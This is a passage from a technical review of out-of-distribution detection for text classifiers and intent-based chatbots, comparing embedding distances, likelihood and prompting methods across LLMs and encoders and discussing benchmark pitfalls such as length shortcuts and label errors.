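With one example per class, cosine similarity reached an AUROC of 90.5% on banking requests, 91.0% on travel requests, 95.4% on film reviews and 99.1% on newsgroup posts. Much of this performance must come from pretraining, because frozen LLaMA-7B with the full validation set reached 89.1% on the banking requests. FPR95 was 51.0%, so a detector set to accept 95% of valid requests would accept about half of the unsupported ones. The classifier would then assign about 41% of the valid requests to the wrong intent.

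The Mahalanobis score's 50% follows from its formula. When a class has only one reference text, that text is also the class mean, so subtracting the mean leaves zero. The covariance matrix is then all zeros and has no inverse, which the formula requires.

The shrinkage method of Talur and colleagues would not help here, because it adds a fraction of the average variance to every direction, and the average variance is also zero. A covariance measured around a single mean for all classes would contain some information, but a chatbot with seven intents would have only seven texts to estimate it from.

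### Lower numerical precision

Companies often store an LLM's weights in fewer bits to save memory. Liu and colleagues tested how this affects OOD detection with a frozen LLaMA-7B, using film reviews as ID text. Reducing precision from 32 bits to 16 barely affected the distance scores. At 8 bits, AUROC fell from 99.1% to 95.5% for the Mahalanobis score and from 99.0% to 96.0% for cosine similarity. This means the share of ID–OOD pairs ranked wrongly rose from about 1% to at least 4%.

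Rounding errors could hurt the Mahalanobis score in particular, because it magnifies small differences in low-variance directions. But cosine similarity doesn't magnify them, and its performance fell nearly as much, so the rounding must also have affected larger features of the embeddings. The test covered only one dataset and far-OOD text. Rounding might harm detection of near-OOD requests more, because they differ less from the ID text.

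### The narrow-cone explanation

Liu and colleagues' most striking result comes from comparing LLaMA-7B with RoBERTa-large after fine-tuning on half of the banking intents. The table gives the AUROC scores.

| Model | Mahalanobis (%) | Cosine (%) | MSP (%) | Energy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 95.8 | 96.4 | 93.6 | 93.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 82.1 | 79.3 | 67.0 | 71.7 |

They attribute the difference to the embeddings' directions. RoBERTa's embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so they all point in nearly the same direction and their cosine similarities differ little. They argue that LLaMA's embeddings are isotropic, meaning they are spread evenly in all directions.

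Their evidence is the average cosine similarity between pairs of sentence embeddings, a measure adapted from Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019). A value of 0 suggests that the embeddings point in all directions, and 1 means that they all point the same way. On CLINC150 and the two domains, the average was above 0.998 for RoBERTa-large and between 0.47 and 0.55 for LLaMA-7B, so LLaMA's embeddings are far more spread out, though not isotropic. The typical angle between two texts was between 2 and 3 degrees for RoBERTa and about 60 degrees for LLaMA.

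A narrow cone can't by itself explain RoBERTa's low Mahalanobis score. Suppose we shift and linearly rescale the whole space, replacing each embedding $z$ with $z' = Az + b$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. The class mean becomes $A\mu + b$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, so the squared distance is

$$(z'-\mu')^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} (z'-\mu') = (z-\mu)^\top A^\top (A^\top)^{-1} \Sigma^{-1} A^{-1} A\,(z-\mu) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

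Adding the same vector to every embedding can move them all into a very narrow cone without changing any Mahalanobis distance. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding 50 to every coordinate gives (51, 50) and (50, 51), whose cosine is 0.9998.

This exact result assumes an invertible covariance matrix. The standard validation set of CLINC150 has 20 requests per intent, so half of the banking intents provide only about 150 texts, too few to make the matrix invertible for either model's embeddings. Using a pseudoinverse or shrinkage would make the score depend somewhat on how the space is scaled. A shift shared by all embeddings would still cancel, because the score uses only differences from the class means.

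Even cosine similarity can survive a narrow cone. If a large shared vector $c$ is added to two embeddings $a$ and $b$, then

$$1 - \cos(a+c,\, b+c) \approx \frac{\lVert (a-b)_\perp \rVert^2}{2\lVert c \rVert^2},$$

where $(a-b)_\perp$ is the part of their difference perpendicular to $c$. All the cosine distances become tiny, but they shrink by the same factor, and AUROC depends only on their order. This may be why frozen RoBERTa-large reached an AUROC of 99.8% with cosine similarity on newsgroup posts, the same as LLaMA-7B. The explanation fits the film reviews better. There, frozen RoBERTa's AUROC was 5.2 points lower with cosine similarity than with the Mahalanobis score, while LLaMA's was only 0.1 points lower.

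Liu and colleagues measured the cone in models that had not been fine-tuned, but RoBERTa's poor results on banking requests came after fine-tuning. Uppaal and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to push RoBERTa's class means roughly to right angles with one another, so the cone may have largely disappeared before RoBERTa produced those results.

Narrow cones also occur in decoders. Ethayarajh found that GPT-2, a decoder, had an average cosine close to 1 between random words in its last layer. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that reads from left to right but isn't a transformer. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) found averages of 0.3 to 0.5 for SBERT, an encoder trained to produce sentence vectors. These were similar to or lower than LLaMA's, but the paper still calls the embeddings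 anisotropic. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that neither BERT nor Llama had isotropic word vectors.

The average cosine is also a poor measure of how evenly embeddings fill the space. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) shows that a few dimensions can dominate it. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) points out that it can also be low when embeddings are unevenly spread. For example, if half the embeddings point one way along a line and half point the other way, the average cosine is about 0. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) instead uses IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is spread across dimensions.

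With MSP and energy, RoBERTa scored more than 20 points below LLaMA. Neither score uses the cosine between two texts, which suggests a simpler problem. The classifier may have been poorly trained, or it may have learned too little from a few hundred requests. Liu and colleagues' main text gives detailed training settings for LLaMA but no separate ones for RoBERTa, so it is hard to tell how much better training would have helped.

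The inspected errors involved distinctions in meaning. When checking a bank balance was an ID intent and checking bills was OOD, RoBERTa accepted most questions about bills, such as "what are my bills this month". LLaMA usually rejected them but accepted "what is the balance on my bills". This suggests that LLaMA learned finer distinctions between such meanings during pretraining. That explanation concerns the information in the embeddings and doesn't depend on how narrow a cone they occupy.

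### Why the two studies of CLINC150 disagree

Liu and colleagues' test differs from Zhang and colleagues' in almost every part of its design.

| | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ID intents | 7 or 8 banking intents | All 150 intents |
| OOD requests | The other banking intents | Out-of-scope requests on varied subjects |
| Intent labels | Both models | RoBERTa only |
| LLM's score | Mahalanobis distance | Likelihood ratio |
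| RoBERTa's score | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance |
| LLM's AUROC | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| RoBERTa's AUROC | 82.1% | 98.2% |

RoBERTa was trained on far more intents in Zhang and colleagues' test. To tell all 150 apart, it had to represent many distinctions in meaning, some of which also help to recognise unsupported requests. Training on seven or eight intents did little to teach it how a bill differs from a bank balance, so it had to rely on pretraining. This fits Zhang and colleagues' result on SNIPS, where RoBERTa was trained on only five ID intents and the likelihood ratio performed better.

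The OOD text also differs. Every OOD request in Liu and colleagues' test was about banking. The out-of-scope requests in the full dataset cover many subjects, so fewer of them closely resemble a particular supported intent.

Finally, the LLM was at a disadvantage in Zhang and colleagues' comparison because it had no intent labels and used a different type of score. Their result shows that an encoder trained with labels can beat a likelihood ratio computed without them, but not that RoBERTa's embeddings are better than Llama's. The most direct way to resolve the disagreement would be to fine-tune both models on all 150 labelled intents and score them by the same distance, which neither study did.

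### Size, data and architecture

Even a matched test on CLINC150 would not show that decoders are better than encoders, because LLaMA-7B has about 20 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large and was pretrained on far more text. LLaMA was also fine-tuned to generate labels. This was done with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed, whereas fine-tuning RoBERTa usually changes all its weights.

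Comparing decoders gives some idea of how much pretraining matters. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on the banking intents. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 92.1% for OPT, 95.8% for LLaMA and 96.7% for Llama 2. These models share the same basic design and are nearly the same size, so most of the 4.6-point range probably comes from the data and training.

Results from a related task also suggest that size is not the only explanation. *ALEE* (2026) tests whether embeddings capture small differences in meaning across languages. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 80.1% as the Qwen3-Embedding decoders grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. LaBSE, an encoder roughly a tenth the size of the largest decoder, reached 87.9%.

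### Benchmarks of text anomaly detection

Newer tests of LLM embeddings mostly come from research on text anomaly detection, where a detector learns what normal text looks like, usually without class labels. Researchers typically choose one or more classes of an existing dataset as the anomalies. Three benchmarks compare many combinations of embeddings and detectors, and they show how much the choice of embedding matters when developers have no labels. All three use frozen embeddings and leave out the Mahalanobis score, so they can't establish how LLM embeddings compare with fine-tuned encoders.

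*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared BERT-base with text-embedding-3-large, a dedicated embedding model from OpenAI. The table gives AUROC for two detectors: the local outlier factor (LOF) and LUNAR, a neural network that learns from the distances between neighbouring texts.

| Normal text and anomalies | BERT, LOF (%) | OpenAI, LOF (%) | BERT, LUNAR (%) | OpenAI, LUNAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
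| News, with world news as anomalies | 74.3 | 89.1 | 76.9 | 92.3 |
| Emotional messages, with fear as the anomaly | 54.4 | 73.0 | 51.9 | 93.3 |
| Positive Yelp reviews, with negative ones as anomalies | 65.7 | 87.3 | 65.2 | 94.5 |
| Positive film reviews, with negative ones as anomalies | 49.6 | 61.6 | 46.9 | 64.7 |
| Text messages, with spam as the anomaly | 71.9 | 78.6 | 69.5 | 71.9 |

OpenAI's embeddings did better in every row, but worse with some other detectors. With Deep SVDD, AUROC on the news data fell from 66.7% to 46.8%. DATE did best on spam, at 94.0%. It trains a transformer on the normal messages to spot replaced words, so it responds to odd tokens such as phone numbers and prize codes.

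OpenAI's vectors have 3,072 dimensions and BERT's have 768, which might explain some of the difference. To check, Li and colleagues compressed the OpenAI vectors to 768 dimensions. On the news data, this lowered LOF's AUROC much more than LUNAR's. LUNAR's fell from 90.7% to 89.0%, still well above its 79.0% with BERT in the same experiment, while LOF's fell from 89.6% to 79.8%, close to its 77.1% with BERT.

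*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) included two small decoders, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and averaged their token vectors. With the kNN score, mean AUROC over six datasets was 62.2% for Llama and 59.3% for Qwen, compared with 67.3% for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. On email spam, the small encoder MiniLM reached 96.3% at best, almost matching the highest result for any model, 96.4%. No combination of model and score did well on hate speech or offensive tweets, where the highest results were 64.2% and 55.9%. Whether a tweet is offensive often depends on who wrote it and why, which can't be determined from an embedding of the tweet alone.

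The kNN results for spam text messages were far below chance, at 36.6% for Llama and 21.1% for Qwen. Unlike the other two benchmarks, this one leaves anomalies in the data the detector learns from. Spam messages resemble one another, so each has other spam close by and kNN scores it as normal. A company that builds its reference set from unfiltered messages could have the same problem.

Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, give the best evidence on what makes a decoder's embeddings useful. They tested versions of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral converted with LLM2Vec, which lets every token draw on the whole text, as in an encoder, and trains the model to predict masked words. A second step adds contrastive training, with or without labelled pairs of texts. The table gives AUROC for the last token's vector, averaged over 12 datasets and 10 detectors.

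| Model | Hidden words only (%) | With unlabelled contrastive training (%) | With labelled contrastive training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 60.7 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| LLaMA-3, 8 billion parameters | 75.6 | 68.3 | 79.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 76.2 | 76.3 | 79.3 |

For comparison, averaging BERT-large's token vectors gave 67.7%, and OpenAI's largest embedding model reached 77.7%. A large decoder doesn't automatically produce good embeddings for detection. Within each row, the architecture and number of parameters stay the same, so training alone moved LLaMA-2 from seven points below BERT-large to 13 above it.

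Using the last token's vector usually worked better than averaging the token vectors. For LLaMA-2 with unlabelled contrastive training, averaging lowered AUROC from 79.8% to 73.9%. It is less clear which detector is best. Xiao and Fan rank kNN first, with a mean AUROC of 90.7%, but that figure uses whichever embedding scored best on each dataset's test results. Averaged over all the embeddings, kNN reached 77.7%, slightly behind LOF at 78.3%. LOF reached 76.3% with BERT alone, so a suitable detector can make up for much of the weakness of an older embedding.

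No embedding performed best on every dataset. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2026) combines vectors from several models, including Llama-3.2-1B and OpenAI's. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* uses a small encoder because LLM embeddings are costly to deploy.

A larger embedding model may also do little to improve a detector that is poorly suited to the data. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tested standard OOD scores on toxic text with Qwen3-Embedding models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger models helped only modestly, and FPR95 stayed above 90% on most of the datasets. The paper's own detector, T3, kept it below 45%.

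## Tests of asking a large language model whether a request is in scope

Besides using an LLM's likelihoods or embeddings, developers can ask it whether a request is in scope by listing the supported intents in a prompt and telling it to choose one or answer "none". Zou and colleagues give the example of a bank whose listed intents include "exchange_rate" and "exchange_via_app", and a customer who asks about an exchange fee. Whether that request is in scope depends on what the developers meant by those names, but the prompt gives the model only the names.

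This method needs no training data and no threshold. But if the model accepts too many unsupported requests, developers have no threshold to adjust and must reword the prompt instead. They get one detection rate $d$ and one false alarm rate $f$, not a whole curve. Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, still compute an AUROC by scoring each answer as 0 or 1. (This is not the Arora group that studied background shift.) If ties count as half, the result is

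$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + d - f}{2}.$$

A model that catches 80% of OOD requests and wrongly rejects 10% of valid ones has an average accuracy of 85% across the two groups. That figure isn't directly comparable with the AUROC of a graded score, which also depends on how the detector ranks the requests it accepts.

### Early tests on ChatGPT

In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) told a 2023 version of ChatGPT to answer each request with a supported intent or "unknown". They compared it with UniNL, a fine-tuned encoder that scores requests by their nearest neighbours. The table shows the share of OOD requests each system detected as the number of supported intents grew and the number of unsupported intents stayed at 20.

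| Supported intents | ChatGPT, names only (%) | ChatGPT, five examples per intent (%) | UniNL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6 | 88.9 | 90.9 |
| 10 | 51.7 | 79.5 | 89.1 |
| 20 | 48.5 | 65.8 | 87.9 |
| 40 | 31.9 | 32.8 | 77.3 |

ChatGPT nearly matched the encoder when there were five intents but missed two thirds of OOD requests when there were 40. GPT-4 was much better than ChatGPT at sorting valid requests into 20 intents (87.5% accuracy against 74.8%) but hardly better at catching OOD ones (49.5% against 48.5%).

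The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. Llama 2 caught 49.5% of OOD requests when Wang and colleagues asked it to answer "unknown", but 28.4% when they asked it to name the new intent.

When the prompt listed all 150 CLINC150 intents, ChatGPT answered about 8.5% of test requests with neither a listed intent nor "unknown". For example, it labelled a question about prime numbers "math", which was not on the list. *TRACER* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also produced seven labels outside the list, including "pause_music", although that prompt offered no way to answer "none".

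### GPT-4o on six datasets

In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) kept the LLM from inventing labels by using tool calling, which makes it pick from a fixed list of named functions. They defined one function for each intent and a "fallback" function for everything else. Their main tests used GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

The tests used three public datasets (Banking77, CLINC150 and DSTC Finance, which has 38 intents) and three in-house collections of real requests to banking, insurance and telecom systems. Half of the intents in each dataset counted as OOD, so all the OOD text was near-OOD.

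The ten methods are a baseline, six that prompt GPT-4o, and three hybrids. The baseline is a small frozen encoder with a trained classification layer, and it rejects a request if the classifier's top probability is below 0.9. The six prompting methods list either every intent or only the five whose embeddings are closest to the request. Each intent is given by name alone, with up to 10 example requests, or with up to 45. In the hybrids, the small classifier picks an intent, then GPT-4o is given examples of that intent and answers yes or no to whether the request belongs there.

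The table gives F1 for the OOD class, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Banking77 | CLINC150 | DSTC Finance | In-house banking | In-house insurance | In-house telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier with threshold | 61.1 | 70.4 | 84.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 79.1 |
| Names only | 71.6 | 84.5 | 90.4 | 77.5 | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| Names only, five closest intents | 67.0 | 78.7 | 90.4 | 77.9 | 79.2 | 84.2 |
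| 10 examples | 68.9 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 86.9 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| 10 examples, five closest intents | 71.6 | 90.9 | 94.8 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 83.2 |
| 45 examples | 68.8 | 90.2 | 95.0 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| 45 examples, five closest intents | 70.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 82.7 |
| Hybrid, balanced prompt | 75.0 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 86.6 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| Hybrid, sceptical prompt | 85.9 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 85.9 | 84.3 | 87.4 |
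| Hybrid, contrastive prompt | 80.2 | 95.7 | 94.7 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.3 |

The best method on every dataset was a hybrid. The contrastive prompt, which also shows GPT-4o examples of the classifier's second and third choices, did best on all three in-house datasets.

The baseline is weak, however. It uses MSP with an arbitrary threshold, and Sali and Toraman did not test an embedding distance. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT had already reached an F1 of 90.3% for unknown requests on CLINC150 with half the intents known, about the same as GPT-4o with ten examples per intent. The hybrids scored higher, though the two test sets contain different mixes of requests.

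Adding examples to the prompt helped the model classify in-scope requests more than it helped it detect OOD ones. On Banking77, ten examples per intent raised F1 on the known intents from 77.2% to 90.6% but lowered the share of OOD requests caught from 66.0% to 54.9%. Examples show how varied the requests within an intent can be, which may make the model more likely to assign similar OOD requests to that intent.

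In the hybrids, rewording the prompt worked rather like moving a threshold. On Banking77, switching from the balanced prompt to the sceptical one raised the share of OOD requests caught from 62.7% to 84.0%, while F1 on the known intents fell only from 93.0% to 89.7%. The trade-off was worse on CLINC150, where the same switch raised the share caught by 2.6 points and lowered F1 on the known intents by 5.3 points. Developers can't know how much a new wording will change these results until they test it, and testing it properly requires OOD examples.

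A hybrid also depends on its classifier, because if the classifier picks the wrong intent for a valid request, GPT-4o can only reject the request, not correct the intent. On the insurance data, which have about five training requests per intent, F1 on the known intents was 85.7% with the contrastive hybrid and 91.1% when GPT-4o saw all the intents with their examples. This limitation probably explains the difference.

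### Smaller models and longer lists

Sali and Toraman repeated some of the tests with Gemini 1.5 Flash and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table gives F1 for the OOD class.

| Dataset and method | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, names only | 83.9 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| CLINC150, 10 examples | 90.6 | 87.9 | 69.9 |
| CLINC150, balanced hybrid | 96.2 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
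| Insurance, names only | 80.1 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Insurance, 10 examples | 80.3 | 74.1 | 68.9 |
| Insurance, balanced hybrid | 84.0 | 84.7 | 81.0 |

The hybrid nearly removed the gap between the models. Judging whether a request fits one intent is much easier than comparing it with 75, so a smaller model can do it almost as well as a larger one.

They also varied the number of supported intents on CLINC150 while keeping the same 38 intents as OOD. When the list grew from 37 intents to 112, the share of OOD requests that GPT-4o caught fell from 87.4% to 78.7% with names only and from 91.0% to 78.1% with examples. With the balanced hybrid, it fell only from 97.9% to 94.9%.

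F1 for the names-only prompt fell from 87.6% to 78.6%, but this overstates the decline in performance because the test set contained three times as many valid requests by the end. The published figures imply that the false alarm rate also fell, from about 12% to 7%. The longer list therefore seems to have made GPT-4o more likely to assign a request to some intent, so it caught fewer OOD requests but also rejected fewer valid ones.

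Arora and colleagues wrote 20 narrow intents for a laptop shop, such as finding a laptop within a budget, and merged them at random into broader ones. As the intents became broader or more numerous, the LLMs' AUROC for OOD requests fell much more than a small fine-tuned encoder's. Breadth hardly affected how accurately the LLMs assigned in-scope requests to intents.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 are several generations old, and the ChatGPT version that Wang and colleagues tested is older, so their failures don't show that current models would also fail. When given only the intent names on Banking77, ChatGPT had an F1 of 33.8% for the OOD class and GPT-4o had 71.6%, though the prompts and splits differed.

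### Sending only uncertain requests to the LLM

Sali and Toraman's hybrid calls an LLM for every request, which is slow. Arora and colleagues measured a median response time of 1.7 seconds for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.03 seconds for their encoder. To reduce the delay, they ran the encoder several times with dropout noise and called the LLM only if the runs disagreed. With 20 runs, this cut the average response time from 2.3 seconds for Claude alone to 1.3 seconds. The combined system's average F1 over six datasets, counting both valid and OOD requests, was 69.7%, compared with 73.6% for Claude alone and 65.8% for the encoder alone.

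Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*. A DistilBERT classifier handles most requests. If a request's embedding is unlike those of the training data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model chooses among the classifier's top three intents and "out of scope".

They also fine-tuned the LLM without any OOD examples. For each training request, they made one prompt that offered the classifier's top intents and another that offered three wrong intents, with "out of scope" as the correct answer. The table gives overall F1 as they sent more requests to the LLM. The public figures are averages over three datasets from live chatbots, and the in-house data are 6,492 real requests.

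| Data and LLM | Few requests sent (%) | Moderate number (%) | Many (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, off-the-shelf | 60.7 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 62.3 |
| Public, fine-tuned | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 75.7 |
| In-house, off-the-shelf | 83.1 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| In-house, fine-tuned | 85.2 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 85.0 |

Sending more requests to the LLM made results steadily worse on the in-house data unless Zaera and colleagues had fine-tuned it. When every request went to the LLM, fine-tuning raised the share of out-of-scope requests caught from 40.3% to 69.8%. But only about half of the requests it flagged were out of scope, with or without fine-tuning.

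The first stage also limits what the whole system can catch. On one public dataset, the strictest setting sent only about 70% of out-of-scope requests to the LLM, so the system would have missed the other 30% even with a perfect LLM.

### Tests on 2026 models

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, given only the intent names, with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on all of CLINC150. The RoBERTa model learned "out of scope" as an extra class from 250 examples.

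| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests caught | 85.6% | 58.1% |
| F1 for the out-of-scope class | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy on valid requests | 89.2% | 96.0% |
| Median response time | 981 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Price per 1,000 requests | $0.25 | No per-request fee |

Claude caught far more out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa, but it also rejected more valid ones. Their F1 scores imply that Claude wrongly rejected about 3.5% of valid requests and RoBERTa only about 0.2%. A RoBERTa detector set to reject more requests would have caught more of the out-of-scope ones. In Podolskiy and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score caught 92.7% of the same out-of-scope queries while rejecting 5% of valid ones. So the comparison shows the weakness of an extra class trained on a few examples more clearly than it shows any advantage of prompting.

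Claude's clearer advantage is that it needs no training when the intents change. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents between two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on the first. RoBERTa scored 96.8% on the first app and 0% on the second, because it could not produce the second app's labels. Claude scored about 94% on both.

*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs* tested newer systems on real contact-centre requests in November 2026. Gemini-3.8-Flash recognised 85% of the requests that matched no configured intent, and Qwen-3.8-27B recognised 81%.

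Both figures come from *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), which also covers a cheaper alternative called a decision model. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines a decision model as one that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without generating text.

One such model, Jev, costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and its vendor reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026). On the contact-centre requests that matched an intent, Jev was more accurate than either LLM, at 92.1% against 86.4%. But it chose "no intent" for only 21.5% of the requests that matched none. Most of the other decision models also chose it rarely, for between 6% and 27% of these requests, though Gemini-Decision-1 chose it for 86.8%. Because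 these models return probabilities, developers could try rejecting requests with a low top probability instead of relying on the "no intent" option.

### What closed models leave out

Users of a closed LLM often have little choice but to ask it directly whether a request is in scope. A likelihood ratio requires the probability of every token in the customer's message under two versions of the model, and a distance score requires the model's internal vectors, but a service that returns only generated text provides neither. Some companies sell separate embedding models, and Sali and Toraman used one from OpenAI to find the five closest intents, but its vectors come from a different network than the one that answers the prompt.

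Arora and colleagues used Mistral 7B, an open-weight model whose vectors can be accessed. They had it choose an intent without the option of answering "none", then compared its last-token vector for the request with its vectors for training examples of that intent. On three public datasets, this method raised the share of out-of-scope requests caught from 21–47% to 72–95%. Accuracy on valid requests fell on all three, most sharply from 68.9% to 41.1%.

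Users of closed models can get a graded score by asking the model how confident it is, or by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared these methods with token probabilities on five classification datasets, including CLINC150 with its out-of-scope label. The average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 57% for agreement among ten repeated answers, at most 66% for stated confidence, and 74% to 77% for most methods based on token probabilities. These figures cover errors of every kind, and a request correctly labelled "out of scope" counts as a right answer, so they don't show how well these scores would separate OOD requests from valid ones.

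## What the benchmarks can and cannot show

Most studies of OOD detection in text use a few public datasets. Researchers either take one dataset as in-distribution and another as OOD, or split a single dataset by class. A high score means that the detector separated the two sets. Whether it would recognise the unfamiliar texts that reach a working classifier depends on what made the two sets separable.

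### Length as a shortcut

When ID and OOD texts come from different datasets, they often differ in ways unrelated to meaning. In Chen and colleagues' datasets, SST-2 reviews average 19 tokens and IMDB reviews average 230, so a program that only counted tokens would separate most of them. Frozen RoBERTa's near-perfect result on this pair is therefore weak evidence that its embeddings capture style.

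Newsgroup posts have the same problem. They average 289 tokens, while the five datasets that Chen and colleagues paired with them as OOD text average 10 to 48. Frozen encoders and LLMs both detected OOD text extremely well when newsgroup posts were the ID text, but a detector that only counted tokens might have done well too.

Familiar and unfamiliar texts are much closer in length in tests of semantic shift, because both come from the same source. Familiar AGNews stories average 23 tokens and unfamiliar ones 21. The averages are 30 and 29 for NewsCategory, 7 and 7 for ROSTD, and 8 and 9 for CLINC150.

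The finding that fine-tuning harms detection under background shift may partly reflect the loss of one cue, text length. Length is a cue only in the background tests, and probing suggested that fine-tuned networks keep less information about it. Repeating the tests on texts cut to equal lengths would show whether this loss explains some of the harm.

Research on images has a similar problem. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) warns that pairing different datasets can add an unintended change of style, and that detectors are more sensitive to changes of style than to changes of class. Its benchmark instead splits related classes within one dataset, for example by treating dalmatians as ID and Great Pyrenees dogs as OOD.

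### Eight scores on the same classifiers

*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) compared eight scores on the same fine-tuned RoBERTa-base classifiers, with five training runs per task. The scores included MSP, energy, kNN and ViM, which combines the embedding with the logits. They did not include the Mahalanobis score.

In one set of tests, the ID texts were HuffPost headlines from seven categories, with an average of 10 words.

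| OOD text | Average words | MSP, AUROC (%) | Energy, AUROC (%) | ViM, AUROC (%) | kNN, AUROC (%) | kNN, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from ten other categories | 10 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Tweets on similar subjects | 30 | 74.8 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 92.9 | 34.4 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 10 | 84.2 | 92.6 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 22.1 |
| Yelp business reviews | 133 | 95.3 | 98.6 | 92.9 | 99.5 | 2.2 |
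| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 96.6 | 99.6 | 90.6 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Texts in nine other languages | 19 | 95.1 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 99.6 | 1.4 |

The film reviews in SST-2 are as short as the headlines, and kNN still ranked 96.4% of pairs correctly, so it must have used something besides length. But it accepted 22.1% of these reviews and only 0.2% of the long reviews in the other set. Length may not fully explain this difference, because long reviews also contain more evidence of their subject and style.

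ViM had the opposite weakness, with an FPR95 of 23.7% on the short reviews and 86.5% on the long ones. Baran and colleagues suspect that it performs poorly when a classifier trained on short texts receives long ones.

Baran and colleagues tested semantic shift and background shift separately. For semantic shift, they trained each classifier on newsgroup posts about computers, politics or sports, and used posts from each of the other two areas as OOD text. Across the six pairings, the average AUROC was 93.0% for MSP, 96.6% for kNN and 98.1% for ViM. For background shift, they trained each classifier on SST-2, IMDB or Yelp and used each of the other two datasets as OOD text. The average AUROC was 81.9% for MSP, 92.3% for kNN and 91.2% for ViM.

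They also created nonsense headlines by randomly shuffling words among the headlines in each category. A person would reject these immediately, but for the seven familiar categories, kNN's AUROC was only 67.6% and MSP's was 59.0%. The classifier seems to depend largely on which words occur, much like a bag-of-words model. A detector can therefore score well on the standard tests while accepting nonsense made of familiar words.

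### Which classes the researchers hold out

Splitting one dataset by class removes most differences in source, but the result then depends on which classes are held out. 20 Newsgroups is an extreme example. Baran and colleagues held out whole subject areas, and kNN's AUROC was at least 95.3% every time. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) held out only the posts about Mac hardware. With a fine-tuned RoBERTa, AUROC was only 57.1% for kNN and 51.4% for the Mahalanobis score. The training data still included posts about PC hardware, which probably made the Mac posts harder to detect.

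Both results are correct for "unfamiliar newsgroups", but a paper that reports only one gives a misleading picture of how well the detector handles new classes. *Text Meets Topology* (2025), which covers texts linked in a network, addresses this with some splits in which the OOD classes closely resemble some of the ID classes and others in which they differ as much as possible.

Researchers looking for a hard test can also mistakenly use a class from the classifier's own training data as OOD. Balachandran found this mistake in a test on scanned documents, where memos counted as OOD although the model had trained on memos and the detector's reference data contained them. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 55.5%, and another detector's was 32.6%, far below chance. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the figures rose to 93.7% and 91.1%.

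The detectors had been right to treat the memos as familiar. Balachandran suggests that a test may have mislabelled familiar data as OOD if a classifier trained on labelled ID and "OOD" examples separates them almost perfectly, while detectors that see only ID data fail. In a check of 12 text and document tests, none of the 11 sound ones showed this pattern.

### Label errors in CLINC150

Podolskiy and colleagues found that some of their detector's worst errors on CLINC150 were actually labeling errors. The test set labels "give me the weather forecast for today" as out of scope, although weather is one of the 150 supported intents. The benchmark therefore penalizes a detector for correctly accepting the request.

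They don't report how many such errors there are, but it is possible to work out how many would matter. Suppose a share $m$ of the OOD test requests are really in scope and look like any other valid request. A perfect detector would rank every true OOD request above every ID one, and would rank the mislabelled requests no better than chance. Its measured AUROC would be

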